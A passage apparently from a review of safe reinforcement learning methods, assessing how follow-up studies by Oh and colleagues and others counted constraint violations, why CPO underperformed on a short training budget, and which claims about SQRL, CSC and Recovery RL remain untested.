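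The count covers only the training of the task policy. It excludes any violations from the earlier phase, when Oh and colleagues trained the filters in the simulator. This corresponds to w = 0 in the formula above, which is reasonable if the simulator is accurate, but training the filters on a real car could cause many crashes. The filter with no violations also needs a simulator that can test each action before the car carries it out.

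The short training budget put CPO at a disadvantage. In its original experiments with the ant, a single batch had 100,000 steps, as many as the whole goal-task budget. Oh and colleagues used a different implementation, but they too found that CPO needed far more steps than the other methods to converge. When they trained it for longer, its return in the goal task eventually matched that of the other methods. The comparison therefore shows that CPO learns slowly from limited data, which matters for a real robot, but it doesn't show how CPO would compare over a longer run.

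These three studies do not independently check several of the original claims. None includes SQRL, CSC or Leave No Trace, so they do not test SQRL's lower fall rate or CSC's advantage over CPO. They also do not compare a shield built from a formal model with a learned critic, or run Recovery RL with its staged failures. Thomas and colleagues ran SQRL and Recovery RL alongside Lagrangian methods, but only as baselines for their own algorithm.
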